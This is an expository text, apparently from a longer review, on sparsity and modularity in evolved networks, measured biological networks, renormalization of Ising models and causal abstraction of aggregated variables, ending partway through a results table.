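In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved modular logic circuits by switching every 20 generations between goals that combined the same sub-problems in different ways, as the forum post *Evolution of Modularity* describes. For example, a network might first have to report whether there are objects on both sides of a small artificial retina, and later whether there is one on either side. The networks evolved a module for each sub-problem and adapted to each new goal by rewiring the connections between modules. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009),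 Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues built a model of the process simple enough to solve with equations.

This explains natural modularity only if environments change in a way close to sparse mechanism shift, preserving the sub-problems and altering only how they combine. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, point out that nobody knows how many natural environments change like this, or whether they change often enough.

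Clune and colleagues tested whether modularity could evolve in a constant environment because connections, such as nerve fibers, take material to build and energy to run. They evolved populations of 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations to detect objects on both sides of an eight-pixel retina. In one condition, only correct answers counted. In the other, selection also favored short connections, although this affected only a quarter of the selection decisions. They ran each condition 50 times.

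| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

Networks with perfect scores existed at every level of modularity, which helps explain why selection for performance alone didn't favor modules. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave much the same result, but making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that networks also become hierarchical when connections are penalized, and that without a penalty they don't, even when the task is hierarchical.

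The most telling result about where sparsity comes from is probably from a task with no separate parts. Clune and colleagues had networks report whether any four pixels were on, which requires information from the whole retina. Penalizing connections still raised modularity, though less than on the divisible task. So we can't conclude from modules in a brain that the problems it solves divide into matching parts, because some of the modules may only reflect a pressure to limit wiring.

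Simulations of gene regulation suggest another way modularity can evolve. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules arise when the same genes must produce a new pattern of activity in one part of the body while keeping an old one elsewhere. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that selection for a second pattern raised a normalized modularity score from about −0.2 to 2.5, and raised it more in networks that were already sparse.

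However, the result depends on how the modeler sets up the simulation. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, hosts and parasites evolve against each other and the target patterns alternate. Modularity did not increase for any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest.

Data from bacteria seemed at first to support the idea that changing environments produce modules. Parter and colleagues ranked bacteria by how varied their habitats are, from species that depend on a host to species that live in soil. They found that species from more varied habitats had more modular metabolic networks, in which the nodes are chemical compounds and the links are reactions that turn one compound into another.

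Takemoto's *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) repeated the analysis for 115 species. The correlation was 0.31 with an early version of the reaction database and −0.03 with a newer version, in which the networks had on average 59% more compounds and 69% more links. In species from varied habitats, more of the new links joined compounds that were already in the database, which probably blurred the modules. In host-dependent species, the additions were more often whole new pathways. The original correlation may therefore have reflected which reactions biochemists had discovered by then.

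### How sparse measured networks are

Ecologists call the share of possible links that exist in a network its *connectance*. *Explorability and the origin of Network Sparsity in Living Systems* (Busiello, Suweis and colleagues, 2017) reports that connectance in living systems is roughly inversely proportional to the number of species or other components, and is close to the lowest possible value. Each component therefore has about as many partners in a large network as in a small one. If every species interacts with five others, connectance is about 10% among 50 species and 1% among 500.

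Busiello and colleagues explain this as a compromise between adapting to change and staying stable after disturbances. *Diversity of information pathways drives scaling and sparsity in real-world networks* (2023) instead derives sparsity from a balance between the flow of information and the diversity of a network's responses, and reports excellent agreement with hundreds of real networks. Limited sampling could also explain the pattern. If ecologists only had time to record about five partners for each species, connectance would fall in the same way whatever the true number of partners was.

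*The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that in measured networks "missing edges are rarely simple zeros". Correcting for missing links requires knowing how they went missing. If every member of a network has the same chance s of being sampled, a link survives with probability s², because both of its ends must be in the sample. A sample of half the members therefore contains about a quarter of the links, and dividing the number of sampled links by s² estimates the total.

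*Partially Observed Sparse Graphs* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate an unknown s by assuming a particular form for how connections thin out among the least connected members. The median error in the total number of links was 27%, compared with 260% for a method that assumes a dense network. But no method they tried worked when researchers found new members by following links from known ones. Even with s known, the error of the simple correction rose from 7.8% to 588%.

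*Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations* (2025) notes that even the "gold standard" maps of gene regulation are incomplete and potentially inaccurate. It also shows that when a system is sparse, a model can reproduce the data exactly and still have the wrong links. Sparsity can therefore make a network unidentifiable, even though other theorems use it to make hidden variables identifiable. Switching off genes one at a time and counting the others that respond is a more direct test.

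In the mouse brain, better detection of connections lowered the estimated sparsity. Researchers trace these connections by injecting a virus that makes neurons in one region glow, then looking for glowing fibers elsewhere. Earlier studies had estimated that about 40% of the possible connections between cortical regions in the same hemisphere exist. Ypma and Bullmore (2016), in *Statistical Analysis of Tract-Tracing Experiments Demonstrates a Dense, Complex Cortical Network*, modeled the noise in 127 injections and raised the estimate to 73%. At that density, the average region sends fibers to about 31 of the other 42 regions in its hemisphere, instead of 17.

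Ypma and Bullmore used detections that human experts had rejected to model false alarms. In 1,720 checks, the automatic software detected a signal 1,616 times, and the experts rejected 773 of those detections. *The role of spatial embedding in mouse brain networks* cites a later study by Gămănuţ and colleagues, which used a different kind of tracer and put the density at 97%. The paper describes the true figure as still under study. Estimates for the macaque cortex have risen too, from between 15% and 45% to about 62%.

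At this scale, much of the apparent sparsity came from the limits of detection. The structure Simon described may still be present, because the strongest connections in the mouse cortex are about a million times as strong as the weakest. Ypma and Bullmore found that the strong ones tend to be short and to form clusters, while the weakest are longer and more random. Like the cubicles, the regions could be nearly decomposable even if almost every one directly affects almost every other. To show this, we would need to measure how much the regions influence one another, since even a few fibers might have a large effect.

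The density also depends on what counts as a node. In a hypothetical brain with 43 regions of 1,000 neurons each, where every neuron sends fibers to ten others picked at random from the whole brain, only about 0.02% of the possible connections between neurons exist. But each region sends more than 200 fibers on average to each other region, so 100% of the possible connections between regions exist.

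Real studies face the same choice. *Inferring neural signalling directionality from undirected structural connectomes* divides the human cortex into 256, 360 and 512 regions to check that its findings don't depend on the number of regions. In metabolic networks, the important decision is which compounds to leave out. Water and ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, take part in so many reactions that including them would link compounds with little else in common. Takemoto calls removing them a crucial step in the analysis, so part of the modularity in these networks depends on a decision biologists make before measuring it.

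## Evidence from statistical physics: whether coarse-graining keeps interactions sparse

Leaving variables out of a description can make it sparser, as when water and ATP are omitted from a metabolic network, or denser, as when the field between electric charges is omitted. Coarse-graining always leaves something out, because it replaces many detailed variables with fewer summary variables. Statistical physicists have worked out exactly how this changes the interactions in a simple model of a magnet.

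### A row of spins

In the basic version of the Ising model, without the sideways field considered earlier, each spin points up (+1) or down (−1). Only neighbors interact, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp(K × the sum of s_i s_j over all neighboring pairs)

The product s_i s_j is 1 if two neighbors agree and −1 if they don't. K measures how strongly neighbors tend to agree, and it rises as the temperature falls. In a long row of spins with K = 0.5, two neighbors agree 73% of the time. Unlike causal arrows, these interactions have no direction, but they can be sparse in a similar sense. Once we know the values of a spin's neighbors, the other spins carry no further information about it.

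*Decimation* keeps some spins and sums over the possible values of the rest. Suppose we remove every second spin from a row. A removed spin has two neighbors that stay, a and b, and adding up its two possible values gives

exp(K(a + b)) + exp(−K(a + b)) = 2 cosh K(a + b)

This equals 2 cosh 2K if a and b agree and 2 if they disagree. A direct interaction of strength K′ between a and b has the same effect if e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, so

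K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

For K = 0.5, K′ is 0.217. The kept spins again form a row in which only neighbors interact, but more weakly. Neighbors now agree 61% of the time. Repeating the step lowers the strength to 0.046 and then to 0.002, without creating a new kind of interaction.

### The same step on a square grid

On a square grid, we can remove every second spin in the pattern of the black squares on a chessboard. Each removed spin has four neighbors that stay, and summing over its values gives 2 cosh K(a + b + c + d), which depends only on how many of the four agree. For K = 0.5:

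| The four neighbors | Weight | Log of weight, minus ln 2 | Sum of the six pair products | Product of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All alike | 2 cosh 4K | 1.325 | 6 | 1 |
| Three alike | 2 cosh 2K | 0.434 | 0 | −1 |
| Two up, two down | 2 | 0 | −2 | 1 |

The new interactions must reproduce the logarithms in the third column. The removed spin affects its four neighbors equally, so all six pairs must interact with the same strength u, including the two pairs of diagonally opposite spins. The sum over pairs rises by 2 from the bottom row to the middle one and by 6 from the middle row to the top, so if there were only pair interactions, the logarithm would rise three times as much in the second step. It rises by 0.434 and then by 0.891, only about twice as much. An interaction of strength v among all four spins makes up the difference.

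Comparing the top and bottom rows gives 8u = ln cosh 4K, so u is 0.166. Comparing the lower two gives 2u − 2v = ln cosh 2K, so v is −0.051. The kept spins form a new square grid, tilted by 45 degrees. Each nearest pair in this grid had a removed spin on both sides, so nearest neighbors interact with strength 2u, or 0.331. Diagonal neighbors interact with strength u, or 0.166, and the four spins of each square interact jointly with strength v, or −0.051.

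Each kept spin now interacts in pairs with eight others instead of four, and it also belongs to four of the four-spin interactions. The diagonal interactions are exactly half as strong as the nearest-neighbor ones at every temperature, but the four-spin interactions weaken quickly as the magnet warms. At K = 0.1, their strength is −0.0002, compared with 0.01 for the diagonal ones.

A second decimation is harder because the spins we now want to remove interact with one another diagonally. We can't sum them out one at a time, and the result generally has interactions at every distance. To continue, textbook calculations often make the description sparse again by approximation, dropping the four-spin interaction and absorbing the diagonal one into the nearest-neighbor one.

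### When no coarse Hamiltonian exists

In the late 1970s, Robert Griffiths and Paul Pearce found that the formulas for Hamiltonians for the kept spins behave strangely in some conditions. *The Renormalization-Group peculiarities of Griffiths and Pearce*, by van Enter, explains that the trouble comes from phase transitions among the removed spins. In *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992) proved that in several cases the kept spins have no reasonable Hamiltonian, even when interactions can have any range and involve any number of spins, as long as their strengths add up to a finite total.

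Decimating the square grid twice, which leaves one spin in four, shows how this can happen. Suppose the kept spins alternate between up and down in a chessboard pattern. Two thirds of the removed spins lie directly between two kept spins, one up and one down, whose effects cancel. The other removed spins form a square grid of their own, in which each link passes through one of the in-between spins. The formula for the row therefore gives each link a strength of ½ ln cosh 2K.

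On an infinite square grid, spins settle into a mostly-up or mostly-down state when their interaction is stronger than about 0.441. If the interaction between the removed spins exceeds this value, kept spins arbitrarily far away can push the removed spins into either state, which affects the kept spins nearby. Interactions that fade with distance can't produce this effect. *Introduction to (generalized) Gibbs measures* (2007) states the theorem in terms of temperature. In the notation used here, it covers every K above about 0.764, which corresponds to temperatures below about 58% of the critical temperature.

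This is less serious than it sounds, because at low temperatures a chessboard arrangement of the kept spins is extremely unlikely. According to *Decimations for Two-dimensional Ising and Rotator Models I* (2021), decimation is well-defined at high temperatures and in strong magnetic fields. Arz (2026) notes in *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space* that the proven failures mostly concern low temperatures and can't occur on a finite grid. Every real magnet is finite, so it has a coarse Hamiltonian, but that Hamiltonian may have to include interactions that span the whole magnet.

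A coarse-grained Hamiltonian can be far from sparse even when it exists. Kennedy (2009), in *Renormalization group maps for Ising models in lattice-gas variables*, took a square grid of spins at its critical temperature and replaced each 2 × 2 block with a single spin in the majority direction, breaking ties at random. After one such step, at least 131 kinds of interaction had a strength above 0.01, and at least 1,223 were above 0.001. These counts treat rotated and mirrored versions as separate, which inflates them about eightfold. With the interactions ranked from strongest to weakest, it took about 850 more interactions for the strength to halve.

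These interaction strengths also depend on how we code the spins. Kennedy counted interactions with the spins coded as 0 and 1. A product of three of these 0/1 variables becomes a sum of eight terms if we code the spins as +1 and −1. In the +1/−1 coding, estimates of even large strengths varied by a few percent with the approximation method. Still, earlier studies had obtained fairly accurate results about critical behavior from a modest number of terms, and Kennedy finds this accuracy surprising. Many of the weak interactions may not matter much for calculating critical behavior.

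### Choosing what to keep

Decimation is only one way to summarize a block of spins. If we divide a row into blocks of two, decimation keeps the first spin of each block, and only neighboring blocks interact afterwards. We could instead take the majority in each block, tossing a coin when the two spins disagree, but this creates interactions between more distant blocks and among more than two blocks at once.

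Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, explain the difference between decimation and the majority rule by what can still vary once the summaries are known. Decimation fixes every second spin, so each removed spin fluctuates independently of the others. The majority rule fixes only a combination of the two spins in each block, so the remaining fluctuations can extend across several blocks. On a square grid, where removed spins can stay connected even under decimation, the majority rule seems to work better.

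Lenggenhager and colleagues propose a general criterion based on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. They separate each block of spins from its distant environment with a buffer of nearby spins, and look for the summary of the block that keeps as much of its information about the environment as possible. They prove that if the summary keeps all of this information, coarse-graining does not increase the range of interactions.

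In the proof for a row, only neighboring blocks interact, so the left and right environments can influence each other only through the block between them. The two sides are therefore independent given the whole block. If the summary keeps all the block's information about the environment, the block's other details are irrelevant to both sides, so the sides are also independent given the summary alone. The summaries of blocks on each side depend only on that side's spins, so they too are independent given the block's summary. A direct interaction that skipped the block would normally make them dependent.

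On a grid, a whole line of blocks replaces the single block. The proof must then also assume that keeping the information for each block separately keeps it for the line.

Lenggenhager and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's premise usually fails, because a single up-or-down summary can't store all of a block's information about its environment. Even decimation in a row doesn't satisfy it. At K = 0.5, with one buffer spin on each side, the first spin of a two-spin block keeps about 60% of the block's information about the environment, and the majority rule keeps about 53%. But decimation still creates no longer-range interactions, so keeping all the information is sufficient but not necessary to avoid them. In further calculations for a row, Lenggenhager and colleagues found that summaries that kept more long-range information generally produced weaker distant and many-spin interactions.

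### Long-range or short-range information

Bertoni and Renes (2021), in *Minimizing couplings in renormalization by preserving short-range mutual information*, argue that a summary meant to avoid new interactions should instead keep the information that a block shares with its immediate surroundings. They show that, whatever rule we use, summarizing one block can create new interactions only among the spins that border it.

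For a row, let A be the block, A′ its summary, and B_L and B_R the bordering spins on the left and right, with B standing for both together. Bertoni and Renes prove that

I(B_L : B_R | A′) ≤ I(A : B) − I(A′ : B)

The left side is the information the two borders still share once we know the summary, and the right side is the short-range information the summary lost. The less the summary loses, the weaker the new interaction between the borders can be.

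This is consistent with the theorem about long-range information, which gives one condition under which no interaction jumps over a block. The new bound also covers summaries that lose some information. The long-range information criterion selects the features of a block that matter far away, while the new criterion limits new interactions.

Keeping long-range information and keeping short-range information are related criteria because all the information a block shares with its distant environment passes through its border. A summary of the block therefore has at least as much information about the border as about the environment. But a summary that keeps a lot of information about the environment may still lose other information about the border, so the two criteria can favor different summaries. Bertoni and Renes leave open when the two criteria agree.

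A summary that kept all the short-range information would hardly be a summary. Bertoni and Renes show that a suitable random procedure could then restore the original distribution of the spins. In practice we have to compare imperfect summaries, and they did this for the square grid by testing all 65,536 deterministic rules for turning a 2 × 2 block into one spin. The best rule depended on the temperature:

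| Interaction strength K | Rule that kept the most short-range information |
|---|---|
| Below 0.157 (hottest) | Keep one of the four spins |
| 0.157 to 0.269 | Take the majority, and let one chosen spin break ties |
| 0.269 to 0.463 | Take the majority, and always break ties the same way |
| Above 0.463 (coldest) | Use the magnet's prevailing direction unless all four spins oppose it |

Two learners could therefore study the same magnet at different temperatures, apply the same criterion and settle on different variables without either making a mistake.

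### Summaries of irregular networks

*The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers, 2022) studies networks that are much less regular than magnets, such as brains and ecosystems. It summarizes them using weighted sums over the nodes. The analysis starts from a matrix W that lists how strongly each node affects every other node. The *rank* of W is the number of independent patterns of influence, and its *singular values* measure the strength of these patterns. If the singular values fall quickly, a few patterns describe most of the network.

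Thibeault and colleagues found such a rapid fall in 679 real networks, including neural, ecological and social ones. They estimate how many patterns matter using measures called *effective ranks*. One of these, the stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It was generally less than 10% of the number of nodes. Thibeault and colleagues suggest that low effective rank may be intrinsic to many complex systems.

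They also warn that effective ranks are often a non-negligible share of the number of nodes, so assuming a low rank without checking can oversimplify a system. In a network with 20,000 nodes, an effective rank of ten percent of the nodes still means 2,000 variables. The effective rank also depends on the measure used. A matrix with singular values 10, 5 and 1 has a rank of 3, a stable rank of 1.26 and an entropy-based effective rank of 2.3.

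Low rank also differs from sparsity. If everyone in a town influences everyone equally, themselves included, the matrix has rank one even though every possible link exists. If the town is made up of couples and each person influences only their partner, the matrix is sparse, but its rank equals the number of people.

Reducing a network to a few variables can even make its interactions more complicated. In an epidemic model that Thibeault and colleagues use, x_i is the probability that person i is infected:

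change in x_i = −d_i x_i + γ (1 − x_i) × (the sum of W_ij x_j over all j)

Here d_i is the person's recovery rate and γ the infection rate. No term involves more than two people. Suppose we replace the people with a few summaries X_1, X_2, X_3 and so on, each a weighted sum over many people. To estimate x_i, we have to combine several summaries, so the product x_i x_j turns into a sum of products such as X_2 X_3. Some of these products affect how X_1 changes, so three summaries interact at once. More generally, if the original rules are polynomials of degree δ, up to δ + 1 summaries can interact.

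The choice of summary also affects whether interactions stay sparse here. If each person counts toward only one summary, as each cubicle counts toward only one of Ando and Simon's room averages, the reduced epidemic model has only pairwise interactions. But Thibeault and colleagues choose their summaries to limit the error in the reduced equations, and those summaries generally draw on most of the network. A modeler may therefore have to give up some accuracy to keep interactions sparse. Even when each node counts toward only one summary, many-way interactions can still appear if a node responds nonlinearly to its neighbors.

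Thibeault and colleagues conclude that many reported higher-order interactions "could be a byproduct of the low-dimensional (macroscopic) representation". An ecologist who finds three-way interactions in coarse data on plant communities therefore can't assume that individual plants interact in threes.

Leaving out variables can also make the future of the kept variables depend on their earlier values. If y responds to x and also affects it, a model without y has to use earlier values of x to predict how x will change. The *Mori–Zwanzig formalism*, which Hajime Mori and Robert Zwanzig developed in the 1960s, gives exact equations for the kept variables. These equations include a memory term, which accounts for the earlier values, and a term for the unknown starting state of the dropped variables. In a causal model, the earlier values would count as extra direct causes. The memory is often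 short enough to ignore if the dropped variables settle much faster than the kept ones change.

### Discovery or choice

Coarse-graining keeps interactions sparse for some summary variables and not for others, and the system determines which ones work. For example, the majority rule doesn't preserve nearest-neighbor interactions in a row of spins, whatever the modeler prefers. But the modeler chooses how large the blocks are, how many values a summary can take and what kind of information it should keep. The system determines the best summary only once these choices are fixed.

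Even then, there may be more than one best summary. In a row of spins with K = 0.5, one learner could keep the odd-numbered spins and another the even-numbered ones. Each would find that only neighbors among the spins it kept interact, with a strength of 0.217. The two learners would find the same law and their variables would be correlated, but they would have no variables in common.

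## Evidence from causal abstraction: when coarse variables have mechanisms of their own

The summaries of a magnet only had to reproduce its probabilities, but a causal model must also predict what happens when somebody acts. We could work out the effect of heating a gas by following every molecule and then calculating the temperature and pressure, or by using a model that contains only temperature and pressure. If the second model is good, both calculations give the same answer.

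### Acting first or summarizing first

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned this idea into a definition. Let X stand for the detailed variables and Y for the coarse ones. A rule τ turns each detailed state into a coarse state, and a rule ω turns each permitted intervention on X into an intervention on Y. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

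distribution of τ(X) after do(i) = distribution of Y after do(ω(i))

The left side is what we get by intervening and then summarizing, and the right side is what we get by summarizing first. Every coarse intervention must also correspond to at least one detailed intervention. If we can add a second detailed intervention without undoing the first, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts.

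In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) describe 99 voters and a campaign that can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of a group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A coarse model that records only each group's total and the winner is an exact transformation, as long as the advertisements are all that anyone can change. If somebody can also bribe the third voter, no coarse intervention obviously corresponds to the bribe. Whether a coarse model is exact therefore depends on which interventions are permitted, and Rubenstein and colleagues point out that their examples would fail if they permitted more interventions.

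Beckers and Halpern think the definition accepts too much, partly because models with different causal relationships can match under a particular probability distribution. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each morning whether a lamp is on when its switch is up or when it is down. The lamp is on half the time wherever we set the switch, so a model in which the switch does nothing satisfies the definition. But flipping the switch always changes whether the lamp is on, and the model no longer satisfies the definition if the coin is biased.

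Beckers and Halpern therefore propose a series of stricter definitions. The first requires the match to hold for every distribution of the background conditions. The next derives ω from τ, so a modeler can't choose them separately. A stricter version covers all potential interventions, not just the permitted ones. The strictest, *constructive abstraction*, also requires the modeler to sort the detailed variables into non-overlapping groups and use one coarse variable for each group.

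Simon's room averages are grouped in this way. The normal modes of the two weights on springs are not, because each mode depends on both positions. If we had started with the modes as our detailed variables, the same rule would have excluded the positions. Constructive abstraction therefore limits how we can summarize a description but does not determine which description we should start from.

### Sums whose parts have different effects

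Early studies of cholesterol and heart disease contradicted each other. Some found that diets that raised total cholesterol increased the risk, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues trace the conflict to the variable. Total cholesterol T is the sum of a low-density kind L and a high-density kind H, which they take to have opposite effects on the heart. A simple version is:

T = L + H

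D = L − H + noise

where D is the risk of disease. A diet that adds 10 to L raises T by 10 and D by 10. A diet that adds 10 to H also raises T by 10, but it lowers D by 10. Adding 5 to each raises T by the same amount and leaves D unchanged. There is no such thing as the effect of T on D, so no exact transformation can keep T and D and drop the two parts if all of these diets are permitted.

Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, work out which sums avoid this problem in linear systems. Suppose part j counts toward the total with weight α_j and affects the outcome with strength β_j. If an action raises the total by one unit by moving each part by d_j, the outcome changes by

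β_1 d_1 + … + β_k d_k

The effect is the same for every such action only if the ratio β_j/α_j is the same for all the parts. For years of education and later wages, this means an extra year of kindergarten must raise wages as much as an extra year of high school.

Researchers who can't run an experiment often look for an *instrument*, something that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through that change. Suppose a gene raises L by 3 and H by 1. It then raises T by 4 and D by 2, so a researcher who uses it as an instrument will conclude that each unit of total cholesterol adds 0.5 to the risk. A gene that raises L by 1 and H by 3 gives an estimate of −0.5. Each researcher has correctly measured the effect of raising total cholesterol through one gene's mixture of L and H.

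Adding the parts together can also change the causal graph. In the detailed system, the first gene affects the disease only through L and H. If the other influences on L and H are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, the data on the gene, T and D look exactly as if the gene acted on the disease directly and total cholesterol did nothing. Tsao and colleagues prove that in linear systems with normally distributed noise, the coarse graph needs an extra arrow from the instrument to the outcome for almost all effect strengths. Someone who sees only the total can't tell whether that arrow reflects a real direct effect or results from adding together parts with different effects.

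### Averages with no fixed causal direction

The direction of causation can also become ambiguous. In an example from Janzing and Garrido Mejia, X_1 causes Y_1 and Y_2 causes X_2, with each effect equal to its cause. This could describe a firm with two branches. In the first, advertising X_1 determines sales Y_1, while in the second, the manager sets the advertising budget X_2 to match sales Y_2. Head office sees only the average of the two X's and the average of the two Y's.

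Raising X_1 by 2 raises both averages by 1. Raising Y_1 by 2, perhaps with a discount, raises average sales by 1 but doesn't affect average advertising. Someone who acts only on the first branch will therefore conclude that advertising causes sales, while someone who acts only on the second branch will conclude that sales cause advertising. As in the urn example, the causal direction depends on which actions are available.

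Each branch still has a definite causal direction, so someone who thinks causal structure belongs to the world can say that the averages are bad variables. This reply is reasonable, but it would also count against many variables that economists use, such as price indices, which are averages of the same kind.

Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, show that summing variables can create confounding. They call two coarse variables confounded if observing the first at some value and setting it to that value lead to different predictions about the second. In their example, two identical shops each sell two products. Suppose the products cost 1 and 3 euros, and their daily sales follow independent bell curves with equal variances. On ordinary days, each extra item in total sales goes with 2 extra euros of revenue on average.

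The first owner changes total sales while keeping the mix of products that normally goes with each total, and finds that an extra item brings in 2 euros. The second owner changes the total by advertising only the expensive product, so each extra item brings in 3 euros. To the second owner, sales and revenue look confounded, although no hidden factor in the shop affects both. Zhu and colleagues also show that when the parts are confounded, a well-chosen mix can sometimes make the totals look unconfounded.

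They call the first owner's method a *natural* intervention, because it gives the parts the same distribution they have when the total reaches that value by itself. They prove that natural interventions keep an unconfounded relation unconfounded after aggregation. Such interventions exist in equilibrium thermodynamics, because the molecules of a gas have the same distribution whether we observe its volume or set it. This may be one reason volume and pressure work so well as causal variables.

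For the shops, however, the coarse mechanism now depends on how the parts vary. With prices α_1 and α_2 and sales variances σ_1² and σ_2², the revenue from an extra item is

(α_1 σ_1² + α_2 σ_2²) / (σ_1² + σ_2²)

If the variance of the expensive product's sales triples, this figure rises from 2 euros to 2.5, although no price has changed. In the detailed model, only the mechanism for that product's sales changes, but in the coarse model, both the distribution of total sales and the rule relating total sales to revenue change. A covariate shift in the detailed model is therefore both a covariate shift and a conditional shift in the coarse one.

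### A bathtub that has settled

We also summarize a system when we wait for it to settle and record only its final state. Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon used a bathtub to study how this affects causal order. The tap determines the rate I at which water flows in. The water stands at depth D and drains at rate O. The depth rises when I is greater than O and falls when I is smaller. Deeper water drains faster, which we can simplify to O = K × D, where K depends on the size of the drain.

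If I is 10 liters per minute and K is 0.5, the water settles at a depth of 20 centimeters, where 10 liters drain every minute. If we then widen the drain so that K is 1, the outflow jumps to 20 liters per minute and the depth falls until it settles at 10 centimeters, where the outflow is again 10 liters per minute.

Someone who observes bathtubs only after the water level has settled will find that outflow O always equals inflow I and that depth D equals O/K. Changing the drain seems to affect the depth but not the outflow. The natural graph therefore has arrows from inflow to outflow and from outflow to depth, although depth determines outflow while the water level is still changing.

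Suppose we compare two groups of settled bathtubs that have the same range of inflows but different drains. If outflow causes depth, only the rule for depth given outflow differs between the groups. If depth causes outflow, both the distribution of depths and the rule for outflow given depth differ. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis therefore favors the arrow from outflow to depth, because fewer mechanisms change, even though depth causes outflow in the dynamics.

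The settled graph correctly predicts the effects of changing the tap or the drain, but it fails if somebody uses a bucket to keep the depth at 30 centimeters. The graph predicts that the outflow will still equal the inflow of 10 liters. With the original drain, the outflow is 0.5 × 30 = 15 liters, and the extra 5 come from the bucket. The equation O = I holds only while the depth is free to adjust. Denver Dash studied this kind of mismatch, where acting on a system and then letting it settle gives a different result from acting on a model of the settled system. Janzing and Garrido Mejia note that such constraints, which hold under some actions but not others, motivated the separate class of models that Blom, Bongers and Mooij introduced in 2019.

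Other systems keep their separate mechanisms. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that settling gives an exact transformation for linear systems with constant disturbances if differences between two starting states shrink at every step. Each variable then has its own equation in the settled model. The bathtub doesn't meet this condition. If someone fixes the outflow at 8 liters while 10 flow in, the depth keeps rising instead of settling.

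### When averages do form a causal model

Suppose there are two causes and three effects. Raising the first cause by 1 raises one of the effects by 6, while raising the second cause by 1 raises all three effects by 2 each. In both cases the average cause rises by 0.5 and the average effect by 2. The averages therefore obey a rule of their own:

average effect = 4 × average cause + noise

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that averages form an exact transformation of such a linear system if each cause has the same total effect and the permitted actions set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both. The parts can otherwise be quite different. Here, one cause affects a single variable while the other affects three. Unlike the rule for the shops, this one doesn't depend on how much each cause varies.

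A weighted average might work where an ordinary one doesn't. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) shows how, when X influences Y over time, each weighted average of Y can be matched with a weighted average of X so that the pair has its own causal equations. Suppose half of Y carries over from one day to the next, and each day's X is added to the next day's Y. Today's Y then depends on yesterday's X, half of the previous day's, a quarter of the day before that, and so on. However we change the individual values of X, only this weighted sum matters for today's Y. Changing a plain weekly average of X would have an ambiguous effect on Y, because a change yesterday has a larger effect than a change five days ago. Fan, Gong and Zhang point out in *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Temporally Aggregated I.I.D. Data* that averaging over time can also hide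 the delay between cause and effect, so that causes seem to act instantaneously.

*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* proposes defining variables by the effects of manipulations, which avoids the ambiguity. For example, the exact times at which neurons fire determine whether a 30-hertz rhythm is present, but many different firing patterns can produce that rhythm. The rhythm can still be a well-defined cause of some behavior if all of those patterns make the behavior equally likely.

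In the cholesterol example, this method merges all states with the same value of L − H. Every diet that raises L − H by 10 has the same effect on D, so the ambiguity disappears. But the new variable depends on which effect we care about. If a second disease depended on L + H, we would need both the difference and the sum to predict the two diseases, and these together determine L and H, so no detail would be removed. For the shops, the method merges all combinations of sales that earn the same revenue, so the new variable is equivalent to revenue and the claim that it determines revenue is trivial.

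Two learners that want to predict the same effect of the same manipulations will group the states in the same way, but they may group them differently if they want to predict different effects. Rubenstein and colleagues also give no criterion for choosing one exact transformation, and so one set of variables, over another. Even a model that keeps every detail counts as an exact transformation of itself.

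### Gene activity in pooled cells

Biologists often measure gene activity in bulk, by pooling the RNA of many cells. Luo, Sun and Zhang (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Causal Relations from Bulk Gene Expression Data*, ask whether such measurements preserve the causal relations inside single cells. Suppose gene Y regulates genes X and Z, which don't affect each other. In a single cell, X and Z are independent once we know Y. A method that looks for such independences would correctly draw no arrow between X and Z.

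Now suppose the activities of X and Z each equal the square of Y's activity, apart from noise, and each sample pools two cells. If Y is 2 in both cells, its average is 2 and the averages of X and Z are both about 4. If Y is 0 in one cell and 4 in the other, its average is still 2, but the averages of X and Z are both about 8. Among samples with the same average Y, the averages of X and Z therefore rise and fall together, so the method would wrongly draw an arrow between them. Pooling more cells doesn't help, because the linear correlation between X and Z after adjusting for Y is the same for averages of a million cells as for single cells. In nonlinear systems, this correlation is generally not zero.

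Luo and colleagues prove that the independence still holds after averaging if X and Z are linear functions of Y, because their averages then depend only on the average of Y and on noise. For the general case, they prove that it holds only if the variation in Y that remains after fixing its average doesn't affect the probabilities for X and Z in a coordinated way.

They tested this on simulated data, with 1,000 experiments per setting. The linear settings used random coefficients, and the nonlinear ones used exponentials, powers, sine waves and functions that are flat up to a point and then rise. The noise was bell-shaped, skewed or uniform. They summarized groups of samples by their mean or median, then tried to recover the causal direction between two variables, using a method that assumes additive noise, and the independence of two effects of a common cause. The table gives the precision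 before and after summarizing.

| Relations | Summary | Direction: before | Direction: after | Independence: before | Independence: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
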